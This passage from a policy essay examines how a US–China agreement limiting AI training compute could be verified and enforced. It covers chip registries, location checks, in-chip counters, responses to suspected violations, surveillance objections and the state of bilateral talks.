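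The sums have to be very precise if the limit is low. For the 100,000-chip cluster in the first worked example, an error of 1% over 90 days is about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is three times the MIRI limit for a single run, but 0.3% of a limit of 10^27. Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of chips running for months. Two thousand H100s running for 90 days perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, so these methods suit a limit of 10^25 or higher. The MIRI agreement is meant to avoid the problem by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips and having them first check whether the chips are training anything.

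### What one state can start alone

Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. This table combines his ratings with other estimates:

| Task | Usable now | Needs development | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Trade data, company records | A registry that follows each chip from factory to scrapping | Engineering work, but no basic research |
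| Locating chips | Satellite images, power records | Software that checks a chip's location | Near future |
| Checking use | Inspections, interviews, whistleblowers, cloud records | Monitoring technology for licensed data centres | 1 to 2 years, according to Plan A's supporters |
| Checking use | The same | Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
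| Responding to violations | Sanctions, export controls | Chips that stop working without official permission | Several years |

The location software has a trusted server send the chip a coded question and time the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

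The United States could start several of these projects without waiting for China. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so Congress could require them to register each new chip and install location software. It could also protect whistleblowers, fund the monitoring equipment and open an American data centre for trial inspections. Fist and colleagues think faster development of verification technology makes sense despite the uncertainty about AI. China could register Huawei's chips in the same way. But the two countries would have to agree on inspections of each other's sites, the choice of a trusted cluster and the penalties.

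The cost should not be a serious obstacle for an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

Time is a bigger constraint. If work on counters inside chips began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. An agreement this decade would therefore have to rely on people and on equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres. Waiting for better technology is also risky. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries and become harder to monitor, and Plan A assumes that untrackable chips will become feasible in about ten years.

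### Responding to a violation

The proposals cover punishing a violation in less detail than finding one. Under Miotti's treaty, governments would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a resolution. The MIRI agreement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project. Signatories would not have to enforce the ban on states outside the agreement, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. Under Plan A, either government could eventually halt the chips in the licensed data centres. Halting the chips would be much faster than sanctions, but a government could also threaten to do it in an unrelated dispute.

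Because inspections can raise false alarms, the first response to a suspected violation should be milder than sanctions. If inspectors checked 500 data centres every three months and wrongly suspected 1% of them each time, they would raise 20 false alarms a year. No agreement would survive if each one led to sanctions. The accused government should first have a short time to explain, then admit inspectors at short notice. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspections when one member suspects another of a violation.

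Baker and colleagues suggest, by comparison with nuclear agreements, that if the government refuses, the other side can treat the refusal as a violation. It would not have to prove what the chips were doing. It could then suspend its own restraint in proportion, and impose sanctions only if the refusal continued. Both governments should agree on these steps before anyone suspects a violation, because afterwards each will want the rules that favour its own case.

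### Surveillance and state power

Some critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia". The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that governments already regulate other goods in much the same way. American factories that make controlled medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that sell them, have to register and submit to inspections. These rules are a nuisance for doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and the rules have not turned the country into a police state. Alexander expects chip factories to be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies.

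Alexander's comparison with pharmacies is persuasive for a registry of expensive chips. Laptops would not need a licence, since Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers linked together. But no foreign government audits American pharmacies or can shut them down. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown because it would give chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everybody else's infrastructure. Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download, after 2030. Alexander concedes that this is a real loss of freedom. He has also recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

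The surveillance objection is much stronger against the MIRI agreement. Its rules would cover groups of chips that a university department could afford. Governments would also question researchers to find out whether they were working on forbidden subjects, and deciding what scientists may study is a far greater power than inspecting a factory. By the agreement's own estimate, thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

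The MIRI team accepts that governments could abuse these powers, but argues that the alternative is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting definite restrictions now to prevent a danger that may never arise.

Governments can limit the powers they create. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only large-scale computing, keeping the underlying data confidential and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Another advantage of a higher threshold is that a rule starting at thousands of chips would exempt almost every university and small company.

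### Talks between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the hotline in Miotti's treaty. It could help the two governments clear up a false alarm, but it does not require either government to count its chips.

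Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid talk of minimum guardrails for AI, but it is unclear whether they discussed limiting computing power. Chips have been an issue between the two countries as goods that the United States refuses to sell. Fudan University's analysis of an earlier Trump–Xi meeting in Beijing starts its discussion of the issues with export controls on advanced chips. According to the analysis, that meeting was important for continued dialogue and a shared understanding of "bottom lines", and no immediate breakthrough was expected.

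Better verification will not settle what the United States and China want from an agreement, because their disputes are about power. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that the United States would probably reject it for the same reasons. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. The two governments would also have to decide how to divide a cap and who may inspect sites with links to the military.

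The technical work need not wait, however. The MIRI team's plan for reaching its agreement begins with transparency and confidence-building, long before any limit. The United States and China could start by exchanging lists of their largest civilian data centres and letting each other's inspectors visit one. Neither country would reveal much, because most of those buildings are already visible by satellite. Both would learn which inspection methods work.
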